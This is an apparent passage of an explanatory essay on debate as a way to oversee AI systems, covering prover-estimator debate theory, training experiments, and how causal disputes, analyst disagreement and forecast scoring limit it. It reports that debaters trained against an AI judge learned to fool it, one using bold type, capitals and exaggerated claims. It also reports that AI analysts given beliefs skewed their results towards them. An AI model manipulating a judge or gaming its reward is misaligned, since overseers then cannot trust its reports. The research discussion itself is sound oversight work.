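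1. Alice states whether the claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A random draw with Bob's probability produces "true" or "false", and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
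4. A random draw picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the sign reversed.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have been through all d levels.
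6. For the last subclaim, human judgement replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 when the human judge decides. Bob can lie early on, but then he must either contradict himself in a later round or disagree with the judge, and by then the stake is higher.

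Suppose eight of twelve studies of congestion charges found fewer serious injuries. Alice truthfully claims that more than half did. The debate has one level and ρ is 4. The table shows what she can expect to receive from three different Bobs.

| Bob's strategy | Opening payment | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answers throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
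| Gives the claim 20%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Gives the claim 20%, and doubts the studies to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the last row, Bob says there is an 80% chance that exactly two of the eight favourable studies are really unfavourable, but he doesn't know which two. This is consistent with the 20% he gives the claim, and it means each study has an 80% chance of being favourable. Alice picks any one of them and says that 80% is too low, and the judge reads the study and confirms that it is favourable. Bob's lie more than triples his penalty.

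Now take the false claim that all 1,000 street records are complete. Bob gives it a probability of zero, so Alice gets no opening reward. He says that exactly one district has a gap and that each district is equally likely to be the one, which makes any given district 90% likely to be complete. When Alice picks a district, he divides its 10% chance of a gap evenly among its neighbourhoods, and then divides the chosen neighbourhood's share evenly among its streets. The judge therefore sees a street whose record Bob has called 99.9% likely to be complete.

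If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her expected gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". Bob hasn't found the missing injury, but Alice can't find it either, so she can't gain from her false claim.

### What the theorem promises and what Bob must compute

The completeness guarantee applies when Alice can answer every subclaim and her way of splitting the claim is stable. She can then secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. If each condition fails on a small fraction γ of questions, the guarantee still holds on all but a fraction 2γ of them.

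Soundness needs neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff over all the questions to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right can earn 0.0039 per question, while one who is right 70% of the time can earn at most 0.0027 plus η. So training her to earn more should also train her to be right more often.

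Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to handle every combination of true and false subclaims. It is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 69 billion for twelve, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that q is a small fixed number. The formula is an upper limit from the proof, and a trained Bob might need far less computation.

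Bob can succeed without knowing the answers because he only needs numbers that Alice can't tell from the truth. The technical name is outcome indistinguishability, an idea that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. Imagine showing Alice a question, Bob's probabilities, and a list of answers. The list contains either the true answers or answers drawn at random with Bob's probabilities, and she has to guess which. Write f for any test she could apply, with a result between −1 and 1. Bob's numbers pass if, for every such test,

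|average of f with the true answers − average of f with answers drawn from Bob's numbers| < δ

The averages run over all the questions, so Bob may be badly wrong about some of them as long as Alice can't predict which.

To prove that such numbers exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination equally likely. If Alice has a test that exposes a pattern in his numbers, they adjust the numbers to remove it, and they repeat this until no such test remains. This takes at most on the order of 2^q/δ² adjustments.

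Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. It proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to find him another way. He also suits only one particular Alice. If she changes her strategy, he may have to change his, so the paper recommends training Bob several times for each time Alice trains.

### Majorities of studies and ten-step plans

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can cause only small errors about its conclusion. Suppose Bob's numbers give each subclaim at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if, for all such numbers and every ε,

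probability of the wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × ε

The 2025 paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. A subclaim's conditional probability can differ from its overall, or marginal, probability. Suppose Bob says that exactly one step of a ten-step plan will fail, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 10% marginal probability of failing. But if the first nine succeed, the tenth must fail, so its conditional probability of failing is 100%. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, which are also what carries over to the next round.

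One of the paper's examples is a claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. Take twelve studies again, with eight in favour. If each of the eight has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 8ε. The majority disappears only if at least two are wrong, so the probability of losing it is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε. Bob can reach this limit by saying that there is a 4ε probability that exactly two are wrong, with every pair equally likely, and that otherwise none are, so ρ is 4.

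If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, the probability that it fails is at most the expected number of failed steps, which is at most 10ε. Bob reaches this limit by saying that exactly one step will fail, which means a 10% error about each step and a 100% error about the plan, so ρ is 10.

| A true conclusion and its support | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | Alice's guaranteed payoff at d = 3 |
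|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of twelve studies agree, and more than half must | 2 of the 8 | 4 | 1/256 |
| Seven of twelve studies agree, and more than half must | 1 of the 7 | 7 | 1/2,401 |
| Ten steps succeed, and all must | 1 of the 10 | 10 | 1/10,000 |
| Ten steps succeed, and any seven would be enough | 4 of the 10 | 2.5 | About 1/39 |

The smaller payoff makes the delicate plan much harder to judge. Bob's error η has to be well below the payoff, or it will hide whether Alice is right. If the payoff falls from 1/256 to 1/10,000, η has to be about 39 times smaller. Bob's computation grows with 1/η², so he needs about 1,500 times as much.

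The organisers could keep ρ at 4 and accept that some correct arguments will lose. Suppose the police records for all 1,000 streets are complete, and Alice says so. Bob can give the same numbers as before, starting with zero for the claim and ending with 99.9% for a street. Alice correctly says 99.9% is too low, the judge finds nothing missing, and she earns 0.001. That is about a quarter of the 0.0039 she could have secured with a stable argument, and Bob has done well by doubting a true claim.

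Splitting the plan differently doesn't help much. Alice could divide ten steps into two groups of five and keep dividing, so that each claim has two or three parts and ρ is at most 3. But this would take more levels, and the payoff shrinks with each added level.

### When rejecting a correct plan is safe

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject correct arguments that are unstable, and describe this as erring "on the side of safety". They also argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. A plan that needs ten uncertain things to go right deserves some suspicion. Alice can add fallbacks, which would improve both the plan and its chances in the debate.

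Whether a rejection is safe depends on what happens next. If overseers turn down an experiment proposed by an AI research assistant, they may lose only time. But if a council turns down a charge that would have prevented ten serious injuries, the city keeps its present streets, which are also dangerous, so the rejection was not the safe choice.

The protocol also treats claims of success and failure differently. If step four of a ten-step plan will fail and the rest will succeed, the only way to reach the wrong conclusion is to be wrong about step four, so the claim that the plan will fail has a ρ of 1. With the organisers' limit at 4, Alice could prove that a ten-step plan will fail, but she isn't guaranteed to be able to prove that one will work. Someone who used these debates to choose policies would tend to keep the status quo, even when both debaters knew that a change would help.

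Beth Barnes, who led the 2020 experiments, raised a similar objection in a comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She was impressed by the proof but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a protocol can always stay sound by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. It is harder to accept the honest arguments that look similar, and the new protocol doesn't do this for her original examples. Her remaining hopes are that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, or that researchers find a way to recognise when the debaters would have known where to look for an error. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments.

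There are now strong reasons to think that better rules won't remove the limit. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits the claim into parts and answers every part. Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he draws one part at random, with higher odds for the parts that matter most, and the debate continues there. He doesn't have to know which part is wrong or estimate any probabilities. Honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of only on average.

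Even so, each debate catches a false claim with probability of only about 1/ρ^d. With three levels (d = 3), reaching a 95% chance of catching it takes about 190 debates if ρ is 4 and about 3,000 if ρ is 10.

Li and colleagues then prove that this number of answers is close to the minimum if asking for answers is the only way to learn about human judgement. If Bob and the judge check too few, there will be some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that they will probably never check. To be right nine times out of ten with three levels, they need at least 52 answers between them when ρ is 4 and at least 800 when it is 10. The proof assumes that every branch ends in a different question. Knowing how people reach their judgements might get around the limit, but nobody has a program that reproduces that process.

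### Training language models to play the game

The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but someone still has to train him. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with language models in *When Debate Fails*. They used QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards. Alice split the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, and Bob gave each a probability. In place of a human judge, the larger models gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final subclaims several times and took a majority vote.

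Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates on each question. Guan and Hou updated Bob every round to bring his probabilities closer to the checkers' verdicts, and Alice every fifth round to increase her reward.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou also trained models with three and eight billion parameters. Bob's errors still varied widely, and Alice's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate with the middle-sized model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although he could see the whole passage.

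Guan and Hou conclude that the models fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting Bob's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. They also argue that a game can reward honesty in theory without giving models a signal they can learn from. Their results support this argument better than the conclusion about degenerate strategies, because Alice barely changed and so can't have learned to exploit much.

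They also call the failure structural rather than merely a matter of scale, but the experiment can't show that. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates were shallow, and they never measured obfuscation. Bob's training also differed from the protocol, because he was trained to match the checkers on each subclaim instead of to limit Alice's reward. The players couldn't yet split a claim coherently, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments.

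Simpler forms of debate have worked better in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report an experiment at Google DeepMind. Alice solved competition mathematics problems, Bob criticised her solutions, and a language model judged the result. When Alice trained against the judge alone, she learned to fool it, and her accuracy rose and then fell. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between her best accuracy with the judge alone and her best accuracy when trained on the correct answers. But Bob learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that every flaw was catastrophic, and the researchers had to limit the length of his criticisms to stop him from misleading the judge.

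These debates didn't use probabilities or repeatedly split claims into subclaims, so they don't test the prover-estimator theorem. But they suggest that Guan and Hou's result doesn't apply to all debate training.

### Subclaims about what drivers will do

Alice can answer a subclaim such as whether a published study found fewer injuries, because she can read the study. The theorem requires that a single strategy available to her correctly answer the main question, every subclaim and every final check.

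Suppose she argues that the charge will reduce serious injuries, and one subclaim is that most drivers who give up their cars will take the bus. Since the evidence is the same in the bus world and the moped world, no strategy available to her meets the condition in both, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the correct side can win. A stable argument doesn't help, because even if she had twelve subclaims about drivers and needed only a majority to be true, she still couldn't know whether most of them were.

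The theorem about training requires the two conditions to hold on almost every question. With d = 3 and ρ = 4, it guarantees that Alice ends up right on more than 95% of questions only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. With ρ = 10, the limit is one in a million. Any realistic collection of questions about new policies would contain far more questions whose answer nobody knows.

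In a reply on the 2025 post, Irving defended the requirement that Alice know everything. He argued that without it, she could use an algebraic trick to restate almost any claim so that it had plenty of independent support. The argument would look stable, but neither side could work out whether the supporting subclaims were true. Irving added that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of one model. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

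Soundness holds even when Alice is ignorant, so in theory developers could detect her ignorance. If her average payoff stayed below 1/ρ^(d+1), they would know that something had gone wrong. But she would still receive the full payoff for a mistake that she shares with the human judges.

### A forecast or a standoff

Bob's probabilities might still be useful when Alice can't know the answers. Suppose 1,000 cities are considering a charge that would reduce serious injuries in 600 of them, and Alice has no idea which 600. If Bob says 60% for every city, he will pass all her tests, because she can't distinguish the real results from random draws with a 60% chance of success.

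Now suppose that half the cities have plenty of room on their buses, and that the charge would work in 90% of those but in only 30% of the rest. If Alice learns to notice how much room the buses have, she can say "too low" for the cities with plenty and "too high" for the others. She gains an average of 0.3 per city before the stake is applied. Bob then has to take room on the buses into account too, and his new figures of 90% and 30% are much more useful to a council than 60%.

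Bob's probabilities are useful even when he can't say which subclaims are true. He has to account for every pattern that Alice could exploit, and if she is a very capable system, that may be more than any human forecaster could manage. Weather forecasters can't say which days will be wet either, but people sensibly plan around the probabilities they give.

But the theorem concerns the accuracy of Alice's answers and doesn't guarantee that Bob's trained probabilities will be good forecasts. Alice does best by answering "yes" for every city to which Bob gives 60%, so if the council hears only her answer, it won't learn of the 40% chance of failure. Training also needs the real results from many cities to push Bob to notice the buses. If people who are guessing give the final verdicts, he will learn to predict their guesses.

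When neither Alice nor Bob knows anything useful, Bob's numbers can pass every test and contain almost no information. The only reason Alice can't show that 60% is wrong for this city is that she knows no more about it than he does. A council officer who knows that the city's buses are already full would have good reason to ignore them both.

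## Disputed causes: when the same data support opposite predictions

The officer who ignores the 60% forecast believes drivers will keep driving if the buses are full. A colleague might think those drivers would cycle instead. Both could know every figure in the city's records and still disagree about what would make drivers change their behavior, because the records only show what drivers did.

Alice and Bob can have complete records from every city that has tried a congestion charge and still disagree about what caused what. They will then make opposite predictions about the next city.

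### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds, and each has a version about the charge:

- **Observation:** do cities with a charge have fewer serious injuries than cities without one?
- **Intervention:** if this council imposed a charge, how many serious injuries would the city have?
- **Counterfactual:** now that the city has had a charge for two years, how many would it have had without one?

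A question about consequences is about an intervention, because somebody is going to act. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define their field as "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions" and note that it needs stronger assumptions than the study of associations does.

Observation and intervention can give very different answers. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invent a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. A drug raises the resistant patients' chance of survival from 70% to 100%, but lowers everybody else's from 30% to zero. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave it to everybody,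 only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. In Pearl's notation,

P(survival | drug) = 0.74, but P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25

Both figures come from one causal model, a set of rules that determine each variable from whatever influences it, including chance. To get the second figure, Bareinboim and colleagues replace the rule for how doctors prescribe with "everyone takes the drug" and leave the other rules unchanged. Similarly, when a council votes for a charge, its decision replaces the process by which cities come to have charges.

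Counterfactuals are harder still. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment can confirm that figure, because nobody can go back and treat them. Before the vote, the council can still choose either option, so it only has to compare two interventions and doesn't need a counterfactual.

### What observation cannot settle

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that knowledge of a lower kind almost never settles every question of a higher kind. "Almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

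For every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but predicts a different outcome for some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains this result.

The theorem applies even to someone who knows every observed frequency perfectly. Bareinboim and colleagues add that "no amount of time or space for computation" would help either. So debate's ability to stand in for an enormous computation doesn't help here.

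Researchers do learn about causes from observations, but they have to combine the observations with assumptions about what influences what. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result.

### Two models of the same cities

Suppose half of all cities have a congestion charge. Serious injuries are low in 70% of the cities with a charge and in 50% of those without. Alice and Bob agree on these figures but have different causal models.

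In Alice's model A, councils introduced charges for reasons unrelated to road safety, such as a need for money, and a charge raises a city's chance of low injuries from 50% to 70%.

In Bob's model B, the charge has no effect on injuries. Injuries are low if and only if the council enforces strict speed limits, which 60% of councils do. Of these strict councils, 58% have introduced a charge, compared with 37.5% of the others, so strict councils run 70% of the cities with a charge and 50% of those without.

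| Share of all cities | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Charge and low injuries | 35% | 35% |
| Charge and high injuries | 15% | 15% |
| No charge and low injuries | 25% | 25% |
| No charge and high injuries | 25% | 25% |
| Low injuries if every city had to have a charge | 70% | 60% |
| Low injuries if no city could have one | 50% | 60% |

Records of charges and injuries can show only the first four rows, and the models agree on all of them. A government would want to know the last two rows before making charges compulsory. Model B gives 60% for both, because half the cities have a 70% chance of strict speed limits and half have a 50% chance, whatever happens to the charge.

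In this example, people in half of all cities have already paid the charge, perhaps for decades, whereas nobody had yet paid it in the bus world or the moped world. Even so, records from a million more cities would only make the same four percentages more precise.

Finding no difference wouldn't settle the matter either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that is uncorrelated with survival in the records, even though giving it to everyone would raise the survival rate from one half to three quarters.

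### Where the debate stops

Alice claims that 70% of cities would have low injuries if every city had a charge. In her transcript, she counts the cities with a charge, counts how many of them have low injuries, and divides the second number by the first. Bob accepts every count but challenges her last step, where she uses cities that chose a charge to predict what would happen in cities that had one forced on them.

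The judge can't check that step against the records. The step is valid if the two groups of cities don't differ in anything else that affects injuries, but Bob says they have different speed limits.

Somebody could test Bob's explanation by looking up the speed limits. If he is right, cities with equally strict limits will have equally low injuries with or without a charge. If the gap of 20 percentage points remains, Bob has to drop that explanation, but he can suggest policing, the age of the cars or how much people drink instead. Records can rule out a factor once Bob has named it and somebody has measured it, but Alice's conclusion depends on there being no other factor left, which records can't confirm.

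Everything up to that assumption is suitable for debate. The two percentages are facts about a distribution, and a judge with a prover's help can often check such facts from a few samples. If both sides also accept a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it influences, a program can check the rest. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether a proposed formula gives the effect of an intervention from observed data, given such a diagram.

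*CIVeX* (2026) proposes a verifier that limits how often a language model agent carries out interventions it shouldn't. The guarantee assumes that the causal diagram is correct and that treating one case doesn't affect another. The second assumption may be false for congestion charges, since a charge in one city can send traffic through the next town.

Nobody seems to have published an interactive proof for causal claims, in which an untrusted system convinces a judge that an action would have some effect. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2022) studies a related problem, in which an expert claims to know the causal diagram and researchers test the claim with as few experiments as possible. Like debate theory, it counts the checks a judge has to make. But each check is an intervention in the world, because observations alone could not show whether the expert was right.

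### How far experts agree

A judge who can't check an assumption can still ask an expert about it, and background knowledge sometimes justifies a causal assumption. Debate theory then requires the expert's answer to be well defined. Several studies have tested this by giving many analysts the same data and question.

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine didn't. The teams' expertise, their initial beliefs and other teams' ratings of their methods explained little of the variation.

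After the teams discussed one another's results, their opinions moved closer together, and most agreed that players with darker skin received more red cards. They didn't agree about why. The most popular conclusion, which 78% accepted, was that there is a link but its cause is unknown. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 3.4 that referees' bias was the likely cause and 4.2 that something unmeasured was, such as how the players behaved. Leaving the cause open was reasonable, since Silberzahn and colleagues say the data could not identify causes.

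In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested an explicitly causal hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and health care. Their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Of 89 conclusions (some teams submitted two), 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not be used to test it. No team revised its analysis after seeing the others' results, though all were allowed to.

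Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that this makes social science look worse than it is. The teams used six measures of support and several of immigration, so they were testing different hypotheses, and most estimates were close to zero. He also objected that observational data were inadequate for a causal hypothesis. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that observational data can still potentially test causal claims. Both points are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because observational data can test a causal claim only with added assumptions, and the teams were free to choose different ones.

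These two questions may also have been unusually contentious. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) used a fairer sample in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. But the reanalysts unanimously supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies. They had also seen the original papers, which may have steered them towards the same answer.

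### AI analysts disagree too

Vague questions can't explain all of the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses with AI systems and told each system exactly which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor then rejected about a third of the analyses as invalid. The rest still reached different conclusions, and on a question about television news and political views they differed even on the direction of the effect. Telling some of the systems to look for results that supported the hypothesis widened the spread. Telling them only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference.

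Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, came closer to the conditions of a debate by giving AI analysts opposing beliefs. On the immigration question, analysts with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration raises support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that it lowers it. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views in a later study that Miao and colleagues cite. (Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between the teams' beliefs and their results.)

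In the logs, two of these AI analysts disagreed in the same way as Alice and Bob. Both found that support for welfare was slightly lower where there were more immigrants. One took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other wrote that the result "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning hidden differences between countries, and then compared each country with itself over time.

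Reviewers found little wrong with either side. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 such analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they read. A judge who saw only Alice's report would therefore usually have no grounds to reject it. Bob helps because he can show that an equally reasonable analysis gives the opposite result. But both debaters can then often produce reports in which the judge will find no clear mistake.

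### What one oracle would have to answer

The simplest version of doubly-efficient debate needs each question to have exactly one answer. If the question is whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, the answer depends on which of the 29 teams the judge asks. The theorem would apply if an organiser named one panel as the oracle, but a different panel could reach a different verdict about the same referees.

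The second theorem seems a better fit because it lets answers vary from one person to the next. But it treats each answer as an independent draw, and experts' answers are not independent when they come from rival causal models. Suppose half the experts believe model A and half believe model B. Alice plans to ask what share of cities would have low injuries without any charges and how many percentage points a charge in every city would add to that share, then sum the two numbers.

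| Expert who answers the first question | Expert who answers the second | Total | Who believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes A: 50% | Believes A: 20 points | 70% | Everyone who believes A |
| Believes A: 50% | Believes B: 0 points | 50% | Nobody |
| Believes B: 60% | Believes A: 20 points | 80% | Nobody |
| Believes B: 60% | Believes B: 0 points | 60% | Everyone who believes B |

If the judge's procedure picks an expert at random for each question, each row is equally likely. Half the time the total will be a figure that no expert believes, and a debate would faithfully reproduce this inconsistency.

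Alice can avoid this problem by putting the causal model into the question: "If model B is right, what share of cities would have low injuries without charges?" Experts who reject model B can still work out that the answer is 60%. In effect, the judge has a separate oracle for each causal model, and each is far more consistent than the experts as a group. The council would learn that compulsory charges lead to low injuries in 70% of cities under model A and 60% under model B. A survey could also measure how many experts believe each model.

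### Finding the assumption that decides the answer

A debate is useful when it reduces many conflicting studies to one disputed assumption. A council might know something about that assumption or be able to find out. Even if it couldn't, it would know which assumption its decision depended on.

Something like this happened when the red-card teams discussed their analyses. One team's leader noticed that several teams might have found no significant effect because they had adjusted for each player's league and club. The records listed only a player's current club, which was often not the one he had played for when he received a card. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to repeat their analyses without it, and let them choose which version to submit.

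Sometimes a single analytical choice explains nearly all of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents analyse ten years of trading in one investment fund. When the agents estimated whether trading volume had grown, 95% of the variation in their estimates came from whether they had counted shares or dollars, which an opponent in a debate could point out in one sentence.

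In other cases the decisive choice is much harder to find. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, but could explain less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of the 1,120 decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered from their AI analysts were missing from the list prepared in advance, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. Bob might therefore have to find a choice that nobody thought to list. He has more reason to look for it than an ordinary reviewer, because he wins if he finds it.

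Agreement after an exchange of views can also be misleading. When Gao and Xiao's agents received written criticism from other AI systems, their estimates stayed almost as far apart as before. The estimates came much closer together after the agents read the five highest-rated reports, but largely because the agents copied those reports. A judge who saw only the final reports might mistake the copied estimates for a consensus.

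### Ranges that a judge can check

Alice and Bob can rule out some answers without agreeing on a causal model. The data and a few weak assumptions give a range that must contain the true figure. Economists call this partial identification.

Half of all cities have a charge, and 70% of those have low injuries, which makes 35% of all cities. Nobody knows how many of the other half would have low injuries with a charge. If every city had a charge, the share with low injuries could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The same reasoning gives a range of 25% to 75% if no city had one. A compulsory charge could therefore lower the share by as much as 40 percentage points or raise it by as much as 60.

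That range is too wide to be much use, and more data of the same kind won't narrow it. Assumptions can:

| Assumption | Low injuries with a charge everywhere | Low injuries with no charges | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% to 85% | 25% to 75% | −40 to +60 |
| A charge never turns low injuries into high ones | 60% to 85% | 25% to 60% | 0 to +60 |
| Under the same policy, cities that chose a charge would do at least as well as the rest | 35% to 70% | 50% to 75% | −40 to +20 |
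| Both assumptions | 60% to 70% | 50% to 60% | 0 to +20 |

Model A is at the top of the last range and model B is at the bottom, so the range spans the two sides' disagreement. A judge can check each row with simple arithmetic. The two assumptions together limit the effect to between 0 and 20 points whichever model is right, so a debate can settle that claim.

Bob can still attack the assumptions, for example by arguing that a charge turns low injuries into high ones in some cities because the remaining traffic moves faster, as one of the London studies suggested. If the judge agrees and drops the assumption that this never happens, the lower end of the range returns to −40.

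Sensitivity analysis, which shows how a result changes when the assumptions do, is another way to use weak knowledge. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes it as an established practice in many disciplines. Here it can show how strong Bob's hidden factor would have to be to explain the data if the charge had no effect. In model B, speed limits determine injuries completely, so it is enough for strict limits to be in force in 70% of the cities with a charge and 50% of the others. If strict limits only raised the chance of low injuries from 40% to 80%, they would have to be in force in 75% of the cities with a charge and only 25% of the others. A factor that raised the chance from 50% to 70% would have to be present in every city with a charge and absent from all the others.

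Alice can then challenge Bob to name a factor that is so unevenly spread. If he can't, the judge would have good reason to lean towards model A. But several weaker factors could add up to a strong one, even if Bob doesn't know what they are.

### Experiments and their limits

An experiment can distinguish model A from model B. If a government tosses a coin for each city to decide whether it must have a charge, the coin replaces whatever used to lead cities to introduce charges, so strict speed limits will be about equally common in both groups. Model A predicts low injuries in 70% of the cities with a charge and 50% of the others, while model B predicts 60% in both. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 190 cities to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if model A is correct.

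Few governments would agree to that, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which circumstances happen to divide people or places in a way that has little to do with the outcome. A common method compares the change in a place that adopts a policy with the change in a similar place that doesn't. In New York's early results, monthly crashes fell by 53 in the charging zone and by 10 in the comparison zone. The extra fall of 43 is the effect of the charge only if crashes in both zones would have fallen by the same amount without it. That assumption would be more believable if crashes in the two zones had risen and fallen together for years beforehand. But nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the charging zone without the charge.

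The results of natural experiments can also depend on how researchers analyse them. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the reasonable ways to analyse ten published studies, most of which used natural experiments or similar methods, and discard the invalid ones before seeing any results. In one study, every remaining analysis found an effect in the published direction, and 30% found a statistically significant one. In another, only 22% agreed with the published direction and none was significant. The published papers did not mention most of the choices that could overturn their conclusions.

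Controlled experiments leave less room for disagreement, though they don't remove it. Aczel and colleagues found that all the reanalysts supported the original conclusion in nearly half of the experimental studies, but in less than a third of the observational ones.

Suppose the trial goes ahead and the results match model A. Alice has shown what a charge does on average in the trial cities, but the council wants to know what it would do in its own city. A charge might add 20 percentage points everywhere, or it might add 40 points in cities with an underground railway and nothing in the rest. If half the trial cities have an underground, both possibilities produce the same average. But in a city without one, the charge would add 20 points in the first case and nothing in the second.

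If the researchers recorded which cities had an underground, the judge can look separately at the cities without one. This works only for differences among the trial cities. If half the commuters here already ride mopeds, but only a handful did in any trial city, the trial contains no example of how such a place responds to a charge. Alice would have to assume that mopeds make no difference, and Bob could assume the opposite.

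## Scoring debates by what later happens

Alice and Bob can't settle by argument whether this city resembles the trial cities, but the council could introduce the charge and find out. Someone could record each debater's predictions, wait two years, and score them against the police records. A debater who had fooled the judge would still lose if their predictions turned out to be wrong.

This repair goes further than better judging because it doesn't assume that a conclusion the judge would endorse is true. But it works only for claims that an event can settle. The city's records can be used to check whether there were fewer than 95 serious injuries in the first two years of the charge, but not whether the charge reduced injuries. In a randomised trial, however, Alice and Bob could predict the difference in injuries between the two groups of cities.

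Someone must also decide what counts as the event. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, describes a bet on whether a particular Claude model would be the top-ranked AI on 30 April 2026. The rules didn't specify whose ranking counted, so the result depended on which ranking the operator picked, and the researchers excluded the question. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, holders of a digital token vote on disputed outcomes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that the answers of two language models, using only information from before the vote, matched the voters' decision in just over 89% of disputes. Alice and Bob could avoid most such disputes by agreeing beforehand to use police records and one definition of a serious injury.

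### Why a score can reward honesty about a single event

Whether the next council keeps the charge or scraps it, the result cannot show that Alice's 70% or Bob's 30% was the right probability. A scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, can still give both of them a reason to report the probability they believe.

The best-known rule is the Brier score. If p is the forecast and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is

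(p − y)²

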